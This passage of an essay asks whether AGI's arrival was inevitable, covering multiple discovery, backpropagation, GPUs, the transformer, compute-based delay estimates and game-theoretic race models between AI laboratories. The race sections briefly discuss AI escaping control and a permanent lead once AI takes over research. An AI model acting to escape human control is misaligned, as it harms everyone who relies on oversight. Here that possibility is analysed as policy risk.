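A 1966 survey of American academics suggests a similar rate. More than 60% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, which seems to support Merton, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. From that figure, Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. The rate appears to be far lower for patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period.

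Clancy uses these rates to ask what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If someone else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54 to 67%. If the yearly chance is 10%, which he thinks plausible for an important paper, the chance that nobody publishes it in that time falls to 12%.

There is good evidence that more important discoveries tend to have more people pursuing them. Hill and Stein found that the most popular group of proteins in their main data drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group, and that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer later received more citations. Clancy concludes that central discoveries have plenty of backup discoverers, while more peripheral ones do not. The discoveries most easily missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterward, because few people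 are looking for them.

Everyone in the field now knows what AGI might be worth, so by this standard it is on the trunk. In 2005 it was not, because few researchers admitted to working on it and much of the field would have called the goal unserious. An invention can therefore depend heavily on a few people at first and hardly at all on any particular person twenty years later.

### What counts as the same discovery

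Many simultaneous discoveries look identical only when described loosely. Ogburn and Thomas list both the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley as inventors of the flying machine, though Langley's full-sized aircraft crashed on takeoff. The two people they list as discovering the theory of infection by microorganisms worked about a century apart. Ogburn and Thomas acknowledge that some of the contributions they paired were much less complete than others, and they mark the doubtful ones.

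Dates also depend on what one counts as the invention. An essay in the magazine Asterisk about building a timeline of some 1,550 technologies gives three possible dates for the light-emitting diode. Oleg Losev had one working in the Soviet Union in 1927, Texas Instruments and General Electric reinvented it in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard made the first practical displays in 1968. A writer can therefore present the diode as a near-simultaneous invention by picking the two American companies, or show a long gap by starting with Losev.

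*What Technology Wants* accepts this point and builds it into its theory. It cites a history of electric lighting that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, who used different filaments, wires and voltages. In Kelly's view, the electric bulb was inevitable in roughly that era, but its particular form was not. This is a sensible compromise, but it concedes a lot when applied to AI, because many of the things people fear or hope for are matters of form, such as what developers train a system to do and whether anyone can inspect its reasoning. Two laboratories could build AGI in the same year and differ on all of these.

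Large modern datasets can also include discoveries that were not independent or simultaneous. Li and colleagues studied 12,564 influential papers and treated them as sibling discoveries when they displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new work without the old. Papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church count as siblings because both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel. So do two 1953 accounts of DNA, one by James Watson and Francis Crick and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. These accounts were not fully independent, because Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick finished their model. Siblings may also be decades apart. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but add that funding and collaboration influence how and when they occur.

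The citation measure they use has a further weakness. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show that when one of two twin papers cites the other, that single citation can in the extreme case move the citing paper's score from the maximum to the minimum, so the measure is least reliable for multiples. Their own method looks for papers that later researchers treat most similarly. The ten papers on which the two measures disagreed most all involved twins of some kind. But not all twins come from separate discoverers, because the same authors sometimes publish one breakthrough across two papers.

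The most important gap in all these data is the people who tried and failed. Merton, who did more than anyone to establish the theory, pointed this out. Historians record a double if two of five teams solve a problem, but nothing if all five fail. Merton wrote that nobody knows how many scientists of what ability must work on a problem to make a solution likely in a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number of grants for a problem to one or very few, its solution "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. The inevitability he had in mind therefore depended on people deciding to keep funding duplicate work.

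### Isolated teams and isolated civilizations

Rival researchers who read the same journals often have the same idea, but this is weak evidence of what would have happened if the journals had been different. The best evidence for convergence comes from people who could not read one another's work.

During the Second World War, seven groups of nuclear scientists worked in parallel, cut off from one another by enmity or secrecy. *What Technology Wants* reports a study by the physicist and historian Spencer Weart, who found that six of them independently derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to work out whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. Three of the six were in the United States, and the others were in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. They all started from the discovery of nuclear fission, which had been published in early 1939. Even so, six derivations are hard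 to explain unless the formula was well within reach. But the teams wrote it differently, four of them largely ignored it as mere theory, and only one of the two that used it in experiments went on to build a bomb.

When scientific communities are only partly separated, their research seems to diverge. In the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Clancy recounts that researchers compared the titles of papers and found that the two sides' topics drifted further apart in each year of the war. American and Soviet mathematicians specialized in different subjects during the Cold War. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on the kind of problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years. These findings are compatible with Weart's result because the nuclear teams all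 wanted the same thing, while mathematicians could choose among thousands of problems.

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Barnett and colleagues write, Aztec civilization had been evolving separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, the concept of zero, money, monumental buildings, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues also list metallurgy, writing and the wheel among the inventions that distant civilizations made independently.

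The wheel is a poor example for this argument. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Workshop Labs co-founder Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Lack of roads doesn't explain this, since the Maya built raised limestone causeways, one of which ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. Historians often explain the missing carts by the lack of animals to pull them. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

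He may underrate the difficulty of inventing the wheelbarrow. Europeans used carts for thousands of years but seem to have done without wheelbarrows until the Middle Ages, so the idea can't have been an obvious next step. But the delay supports his wider argument, because the wheelbarrow is another useful device that people could have made and didn't. The hourglass is a third. Asterisk notes that glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, while the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Drago adds that people lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. A defender of convergence could reply that the toys prove Mesoamericans did invent the wheel and only failed to adopt it. This is true, but adoption is what changes how people live, and opponents of AGI hope to prevent adoption too.

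The broad similarities between the Old World and the New are still impressive, and they are better evidence than any list of patents because hardly anything could have passed between the two. But there are very few such comparisons. People invented writing independently three or four times, and the Incas ran a large empire without it in the usual sense. Mesopotamian writing is also more than 2,000 years older than any known from Mesoamerica. These comparisons therefore do little to show whether AGI could be delayed by fifty years.

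### Cases from AI

AI research has produced several near-simultaneous discoveries of its own. The oldest well-known example is backpropagation, the method by which nearly all neural networks learn. It works backward from the network's output to calculate how much each adjustable number contributed to an error. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general technique in his 1970 master's thesis as a way to analyze rounding errors in long calculations. Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 Harvard dissertation and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun developed their own versions in the 1980s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams then made the method famous with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986).

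These people worked fairly independently, in different countries and partly in different fields, and the later ones seem not to have known of Linnainmaa's thesis. So the algorithm would very likely have been discovered without any one of them. But Linnainmaa was not trying to make machines learn, and sixteen years passed between his thesis and the 1986 paper, so the discoveries were only loosely simultaneous. The 1986 paper set off a wave of neural network research, which his thesis had not done. This fits Merton's earlier observation that a discovery often goes unnoticed the first time. He called additional discoverers "redundant, but not necessarily superfluous" because they make it more likely that other scientists will take up the discovery.

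The second case is the use of graphics chips, designed for video games, to train image-recognition networks. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at a laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, trained networks on such chips and won a contest in recognizing German traffic signs, making fewer errors than human volunteers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won a much larger contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Their error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and the result persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks.

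The Toronto group cannot count as an independent discoverer in Merton's sense, since its paper cites the Lugano work. Both teams also used a network design that LeCun had developed in the late 1980s and programming tools that the chip maker Nvidia had released in 2007. But this matters less than it seems for judging whether either team was necessary, because both small groups had working systems within about a year of each other, on chips that anyone could buy in a shop. If the Toronto researchers had stayed out of the 2012 contest, someone else would probably have got a similar result within a few years, though perhaps with less publicity.

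Reasoning models came next. Developers train these language models, by rewarding correct answers, to write out a long chain of working before they reply. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Its announcement included charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent thinking, but OpenAI kept the method secret. Google released a reasoning model in December. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published reports on their models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, and Anthropic released one in February. Five companies had produced reasoning models in less than six months.

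Much of this was imitation. After September, every laboratory knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, which removes most of the risk in research. OpenAI also told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models in training. But in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, so it was already working in that direction. The case is strong evidence that a laboratory cannot keep this kind of lead for long, but weaker evidence about when reasoning models would have appeared if OpenAI had never built one. A delay of more than a year or two seems unlikely.

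In the most recent case, AI systems made the discovery. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of short logical conditions. It held that the worst-case running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT grows exponentially with *n*, and theorists had relied on it for about 25 years. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI. Anthropic posted a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on October 16 with no human input.

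Claude found the algorithm ten days before OpenAI released anything, so it cannot have copied the published proof. In this respect the two discoveries are more independent than those of the Toronto team or the companies that followed o1. They are less independent than Bell's and Gray's in other ways, because Anthropic and OpenAI train similar kinds of network by similar methods on much the same published mathematics, and both had decided to use computing power for problems of this sort.

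The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This suggests that people may have been able to refute the hypothesis for some time, and that too few had tried because they believed it. The difference in 2026 was that two companies had machines able to refute it. If either company had not worked on 3-SAT, the other would still have refuted the hypothesis that month. But both discoveries resulted from earlier decisions to build such machines, so comparing the discoveries cannot show whether those decisions could have gone differently.

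## Whether the route to today's AI was fixed in advance

Both models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis were large neural networks trained mostly on text written by people. One explanation is that computing power became so cheap that somebody was bound to train networks like these at about this time. Another is that AI took its present form through events that could have gone differently, such as a funding dispute in the 1960s, the growth of the video game market and Google's decision to publish a paper in 2017. Both explanations could be partly right.

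### Cheaper computing

The argument from the price of computing is older than the current boom. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the human retina with computer vision programs that did a similar job, then scaled up to the whole brain. He estimated that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. He didn't know which methods would work or which companies would exist, yet he picked the decade in which machines began to do much of what people do. This may have been partly luck, since his figure for the brain could easily have been wrong by a factor of a hundred, which would have moved the date by roughly a decade.

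The best-known version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that tried to encode what grandmasters know.

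Neural networks, one of the main ideas behind today's AI, were ready decades before computers were fast enough to make full use of them. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs spent three days training a small network to read handwritten digits. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it for *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). The basic recipe had hardly changed in the meantime, but his laptop trained the network in about 90 seconds.

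Barnett and colleagues used Nvidia's revenue to estimate that the computing power for GPT-4 existed two years before OpenAI trained it. But by 2020 Nvidia was earning nearly as much from data centers as from games, largely because companies wanted chips for machine learning. If neural networks had stayed unfashionable, Nvidia would have sold fewer of those chips, and enough computing power would have become available later. The estimate also assumes OpenAI's methods, and worse methods would have needed far more computing power. It is good evidence that OpenAI acted quickly once it could train GPT-4, but the computing power was available by then partly because of earlier enthusiasm for AI.

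The falling price of computing also explains only part of the growth in AI training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, which compounds to about 1.3 million-fold over a decade. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would account for a 32-fold increase over the same period. Even if chips designed for AI had improved a thousandfold, developers would still have needed more than another thousandfold from bigger budgets and longer training. Chip prices fall for everyone, partly because chip makers planned around Moore's law, but someone has to approve each budget increase.

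The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days, in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), that people had contributed more than Sutton allowed. He pointed out that image-recognition networks succeed because people designed them to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. That design uses human knowledge too, though of a very general kind.

Sutton's lesson also doesn't determine what kind of machine gets built. He favors search and learning, but large language models learn first from human writing. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes as aiming to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. If that works, the same cheap computing could have led to quite different machines.

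### The perceptron controversy

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used money from the US Navy to build a learning machine called the perceptron. It had 400 light sensors and learned to sort simple images, using electric motors to adjust its settings after mistakes. A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold.

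Such a device cannot do some simple tasks. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *θ*, and should switch on only when exactly one input is 1. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *θ* is at least 0. It must switch on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* are both greater than *θ*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*θ*, and therefore greater than *θ*, so the device also switches on when both inputs are 1, whatever the weights. A network with an extra layer can do the task easily, but in the 1960s nobody had a good way to train one.

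Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved many results about the limits of single-layer neural networks in *Perceptrons* (1969). They had no comparable proof for networks with more layers, only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile." In the usual history, their book showed that neural networks were a dead end, and researchers dropped them until backpropagation revived the field in the 1980s.

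The sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputed this in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He found that researchers at the time disagreed considerably about what the proofs implied. In his view, people came to treat the proofs as settling the question because symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, was becoming established, and its supporters needed to justify their claim to money and authority. When interest in neural networks revived, researchers rewrote the history of the dispute.

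If Olazaran is right, the proofs alone did not force anyone to abandon neural networks. But more funding for Rosenblatt's successors probably would not have produced something like ChatGPT much sooner. If computing per dollar grew 32-fold a decade, a dollar bought about three million times as much computing in 2012 as in 1969, and no plausible grant could have made up the difference. Better funding might have produced useful networks for reading checks or recognizing speech some years earlier, and it would have kept more people in the field. By the early 2000s only a few groups were still working seriously on deep networks. A Canadian research institute supported several of their leaders through a small program that Hinton ran from 2004, and in a field that small, one funder's decision to withdraw could have delayed progress by a decade.

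The economist Giovanni Dosi described the general pattern in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). Engineers who share a view of which problems matter and which methods work follow a particular line of improvement, which he called a technological trajectory. Markets, institutions and public money help to select the shared view. Progress along the trajectory then gathers momentum, and engineers tend not to see the alternatives. A technology can therefore seem inevitable to the people improving it because it was chosen over its rivals before they joined the field. This was true of symbolic AI in 1975 and is true of neural networks now.

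Early events can also make one line of development easier to continue than its rivals, which economists call path dependence. Brian Arthur modeled it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). If each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, a small, accidental lead can grow until nobody has a reason to switch, even if the losing technology would have been better in the long run. His result requires returns to keep rising with adoption. This is roughly true of AI, where each success has brought more software, more trained staff and better-suited chips.

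### Chips made for games

A graphics chip draws a frame of a video game by doing the same arithmetic for millions of pixels at once, whereas an ordinary processor is built to do a few things at a time. Training a neural network takes very similar arithmetic on millions of weights. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that graphics chips trained some networks up to 70 times as fast as a two-core processor. At the pace of Moore's law, an improvement that large takes about twelve years.

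*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by Sara Hooker, then at Google, describes how an idea can win by luck, because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example of an early loser is the neural network, which lacked suitable chips for decades. She notes that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and that a year later another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

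Demand for computers that could do many things at once came from weather and physics research as well as from games, but scientists alone may have been too few to pay for rapid development. Thinking Machines, founded with AI in mind, sold computers with thousands of processors working in parallel and went bankrupt in 1994. Games supplied tens of millions of buyers. Without them, similar chips would probably have arrived some years later and at much higher prices, so small groups like Hinton's might not have been the first to use them.

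After 2012, chip makers began designing hardware specifically for neural networks. This has made it harder for other approaches to succeed, since a new method now has to compete on machines built for neural networks.

### The transformer, OpenAI and ChatGPT

Until 2017 most language networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word after another. Each step needs the result of the last, so a graphics chip running an LSTM is idle much of the time. In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a design that avoids this delay by comparing all the words in a passage with one another at once. The transformer was a good idea that also suited existing chips, and nearly every leading language model since has used some version of it.

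Drago argues that decisions like this one advanced AI well before it was economically viable. He writes that publishing the transformer was not the most profitable thing Google could have done, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. He adds that today's investment boom followed from the release of ChatGPT, which most people at OpenAI did not expect to succeed. He concludes that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer.

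Keeping the transformer secret would probably have given Google a lead of only a year or two. A month before the transformer paper appeared, Facebook researchers published another language network that could read text in parallel. All eight Google researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left the company, taking what they knew with them.

OpenAI would have been harder to replace. Its donors pledged $1 billion in 2015, though OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from others. This money was enough to pay for experiments with no obvious product. In early 2017, before the transformer, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained an LSTM to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that a single unit in it tracked whether a review was favorable. Radford then applied the same approach to a transformer,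 which became the first GPT. Other groups were also pretraining networks on text by 2018, so the method would have appeared anyway, but few were as willing to keep spending more on larger networks.

By 2022 Google had chatbots it had not released to the general public, and Anthropic was holding back one it had trained that summer. If OpenAI had canceled ChatGPT, someone else would presumably have released something similar within a year or two. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so if OpenAI had never existed, Anthropic's chatbot would probably not have existed either.

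Drago's estimate of decades is too confident. He supports it by noting that experts' forecasts of the time left until AGI have shrunk tenfold since 2020. Forecasts can shrink either because events have sped up or because the experts were wrong about what was already coming.

### How long a missing idea would delay AI

A rough calculation can replace some of this guesswork. Effective computing power is the amount of computing that goes into training, multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it. Suppose that a capability appears when effective computing power reaches some level, and that this power grows *g*-fold a year. Now remove an idea that let developers get the same result with *f* times less computing. Effective computing power is then *f* times lower at every date, and developers need *d* years to make up the difference, where

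*g*ᵈ = *f*, so *d* = log *f* / log *g*

Computing used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Estimates of the yearly improvement in methods between 2012 and 2023 range from 2.1-fold, extrapolated by Gundlach and colleagues, to 2.8-fold, from an earlier study they cite. Multiplying the two rates gives total growth of 9- to 12-fold a year, or roughly tenfold. At that rate, losing an idea that cuts the computing needed thirtyfold would delay progress by log 30 / log 10, or about one and a half years.

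Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and measured how much computing each needed to reach the same accuracy. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extended the curves to larger models and estimate that the transformer would be 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017's models and 352 times as efficient at the scale of 2023's.

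| Saving from the idea | Delay if growth is tenfold a year | Delay if 4.1-fold (computing only) | Delay if 1.41-fold (Moore's law only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9-fold | 0.9 years | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| 30-fold | 1.5 years | 2.4 years | 10 years |
| 77-fold | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 13 years |
| 352-fold | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 17 years |

The column for tenfold growth gives too short a time for the transformer. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the improvement in methods that Gundlach and colleagues measured at 2023's scale, so the growth rate would also have been lower without the transformer. At that lower rate, making up for a 352-fold saving would take about three and a half years.

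There are other reasons to expect a shorter delay. The saving should be measured against the best substitute researchers would have found, and by 2023 they had designs that competed with the transformer at small sizes. The gains from different ideas also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined changes they had tested separately, the total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The largest figures also come from extrapolating to training runs many thousands of times bigger than any in the experiments, with LSTMs that nobody had tuned for that scale.

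Most ideas are much smaller than the transformer, and very few people have had one worth a hundredfold gain. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train the same small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements since May 2024 added up to a 33-fold speedup, an average of about 4% each. Under tenfold growth, losing a typical one would delay a capability by about a week. A researcher whose ideas are of that size is therefore probably right if she says that AI would arrive at about the same time without her.

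### When growth depends on results

The calculation so far assumes that growth would have continued regardless. But investors and executives raised budgets because earlier models had impressed them. The 2012 image contest brought companies into the field, and ChatGPT brought in far more money.

Suppose instead that effective computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper until a demonstration persuades investors, and then grows tenfold a year. An idea that makes the demonstration possible by multiplying effective computing power by thirty brings it forward by almost ten years, and everything that follows also comes sooner. Ten years is too high an estimate for an idea from 2017, because computing for AI was already growing about fourfold a year. But that growth was a response to earlier successes, so the tenfold column probably understates how much time the early ideas saved.

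The falling price of computing limits how long such delays can last. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. After ten more years of Moore's law, the same training would cost about $3 million, which many universities and small companies could raise without having seen a successful chatbot. If researchers had only LSTMs and needed 352 times as much computing, the cost would have been about $35 billion in 2022, $1.1 billion in 2032 and $35 million in 2042. This is the best version of the argument from cheap computing because it doesn't depend on the enthusiasm of any particular company or investor. Somebody will eventually be able to afford the experiment and try it out of curiosity.

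Some ideas look useless until somebody spends a lot on them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run but 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers without large budgets might try such a method and discard it. A world that invested less in AI would therefore also have discovered fewer of the ideas that make investment worthwhile.

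Recent measurements show that the pace of progress can be uneven even at one rich company. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

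Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

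Cheaper chips cannot explain a jump like this, since their price did not suddenly start falling seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. Commenting on the METR analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated ideas at once. If so, much of the 2026 burst could have come earlier. Pachocki writes that deep learning has a long history of people missing simple insights for years. Such insights are counterexamples to Barnett and colleagues' claim that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites.

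Yet OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their loss barely changed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's record, comparing loss with an index of general capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The gains came mainly from the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. When one way of improving the models stalled, another took over, as one would expect if overall progress were robust but any particular source of it could fail.

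Companies may also have adopted the same method at different times. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may explain both changes. If so, Anthropic was more than a year behind OpenAI in using a method that everyone knew existed.

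The use of AI in research may instead explain most of Anthropic's acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that it could account for about 80%. If this is right, growth now depends on earlier results even more directly than when those results had to attract investment first, because a better model speeds up work on the next one. A delay in developing models that could speed up research would then have delayed the faster growth too.

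Recent models also owe less to computing than the price argument would predict. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, and that much recent progress came from better algorithms. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so these models used less than five times as many. Four years of growth at 4.1-fold a year would have meant nearly 300 times as many.

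### What was settled and what was open

By the 1990s, if not earlier, it seems somebody was eventually going to build very capable learning machines, even if particular events had gone differently. Computing was getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI, the basic methods had been published, and more people could afford to try them each year.

The date was much less settled. Removing one major idea or company after 2017 would probably have delayed today's AI by between a few months and four years. Removing several together, or the early successes that attracted investment, might have delayed it by ten or twenty years. Four years is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the first steep fall in OpenAI's loss, though it may seem short in the history of technology.

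The form AI took was also not fixed in advance, at least in ways that matter to the people who live with it. DeepMind spent much of the 2010s training agents to win games by trial and error. If that approach had reached general ability first, the leading systems might have learned less from human writing and might not have written out their reasoning in readable English. Some kind of neural network was probably the most likely outcome after 2012, but systems that learn first by imitating human text were only one of the available designs.

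The most accidental part of the route was who built the models. Google might well have trained the leading models in any case, since it had the researchers, the data and its own chips. But OpenAI depended on a handful of donors, and Anthropic depended on people who had met at OpenAI. If those donors had declined in 2015, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, might not exist.

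## Competition and the claim that no one can stop alone

In 2015 a few donors could have kept OpenAI from starting. By 2026 its chief executive could still cancel a training run, as could the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No law or contract obliged any of them to train a larger model, but each was under pressure to do so because they had reason to expect the others to carry on.

In a collective action problem, each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. The head of a laboratory in this situation can be free to stop and still sincerely believe that stopping would be pointless. Whether AI laboratories are in this situation depends on what they stand to gain and lose, and people disagree about that.

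### A game with two laboratories

Suppose that laboratories A and B must each choose between racing and pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A laboratory that races while the other paces captures the market, which is worth 4. If both pace, each gets 3. If both race, they cut corners and get 1 each. A laboratory that paces while the other races gets 0. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first:

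| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If laboratory B paces, laboratory A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by pacing. A promise to pace does not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each laboratory still does better by breaking it.

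If the reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, neither laboratory gains by switching to racing when both are pacing, since it would get 2 instead of 3. Joint racing is also stable, because a laboratory that slowed down by itself would drop from 1 to 0. The result now depends on whether each laboratory trusts the other to pace. If A thinks that B will pace with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from pacing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it does better by pacing whenever *p* is above one half.

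A fine for breaking an agreement could lower the reward in this way, and so could danger to the racer. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0. The expected reward then falls from 4 to 2 for racing alone and from 1 to 0.5 for racing together, so A should pace if *p* is above one third. Laboratories that are more afraid of AI should therefore find it easier to cooperate, as long as their rivals are afraid of it too.

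Repetition also helps. Return to the original payoffs, but let the laboratories choose again every month, and let each value a payoff next month at *δ* times the same payoff today. Each paces until it sees the other racing and then races forever. A laboratory that cheats gets 4 a month until its rival notices, *k* months later, and 1 a month from then on. Pacing is at least as good as cheating if

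*δ*ᵏ ≥ 1/3

With *δ* at 0.9, cheating is worthwhile only if the rival takes at least eleven months to notice. All this assumes that the rival can still retaliate. If a lead of a few months became permanent, perhaps because AI had taken over the research, there would be no later round in which the rival could punish the cheater.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed five conditions that favor cooperation between AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), each corresponding to a number in the game. Companies cooperate more readily if they trust one another (a higher *p*), benefit greatly from joint caution (the 3), lose little by being cautious alone (the 0), gain little by exploiting another's caution (the 4), and do badly when all are careless (the 1). The list is useful because people can change most of these numbers. Inspectors raise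 trust, for example, and legal liability makes cheating less profitable. Askell and her colleagues argued only that competition could create a collective action problem, and left open how the answer would change with more developers or with governments in charge.

By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma that neither can escape. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so both states cut it to the minimum. The paper leaves safety out of the formula because it considers defeat by a rival an immediate danger and loss of control of AI a future one. But this means that a state in the model loses nothing if its AI escapes control, so the conclusion follows from the choice of formula. The conclusion is less persuasive because governments are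 not indifferent to such a disaster.

### What the race models show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, so teams gain little by skimping on safety.

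Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

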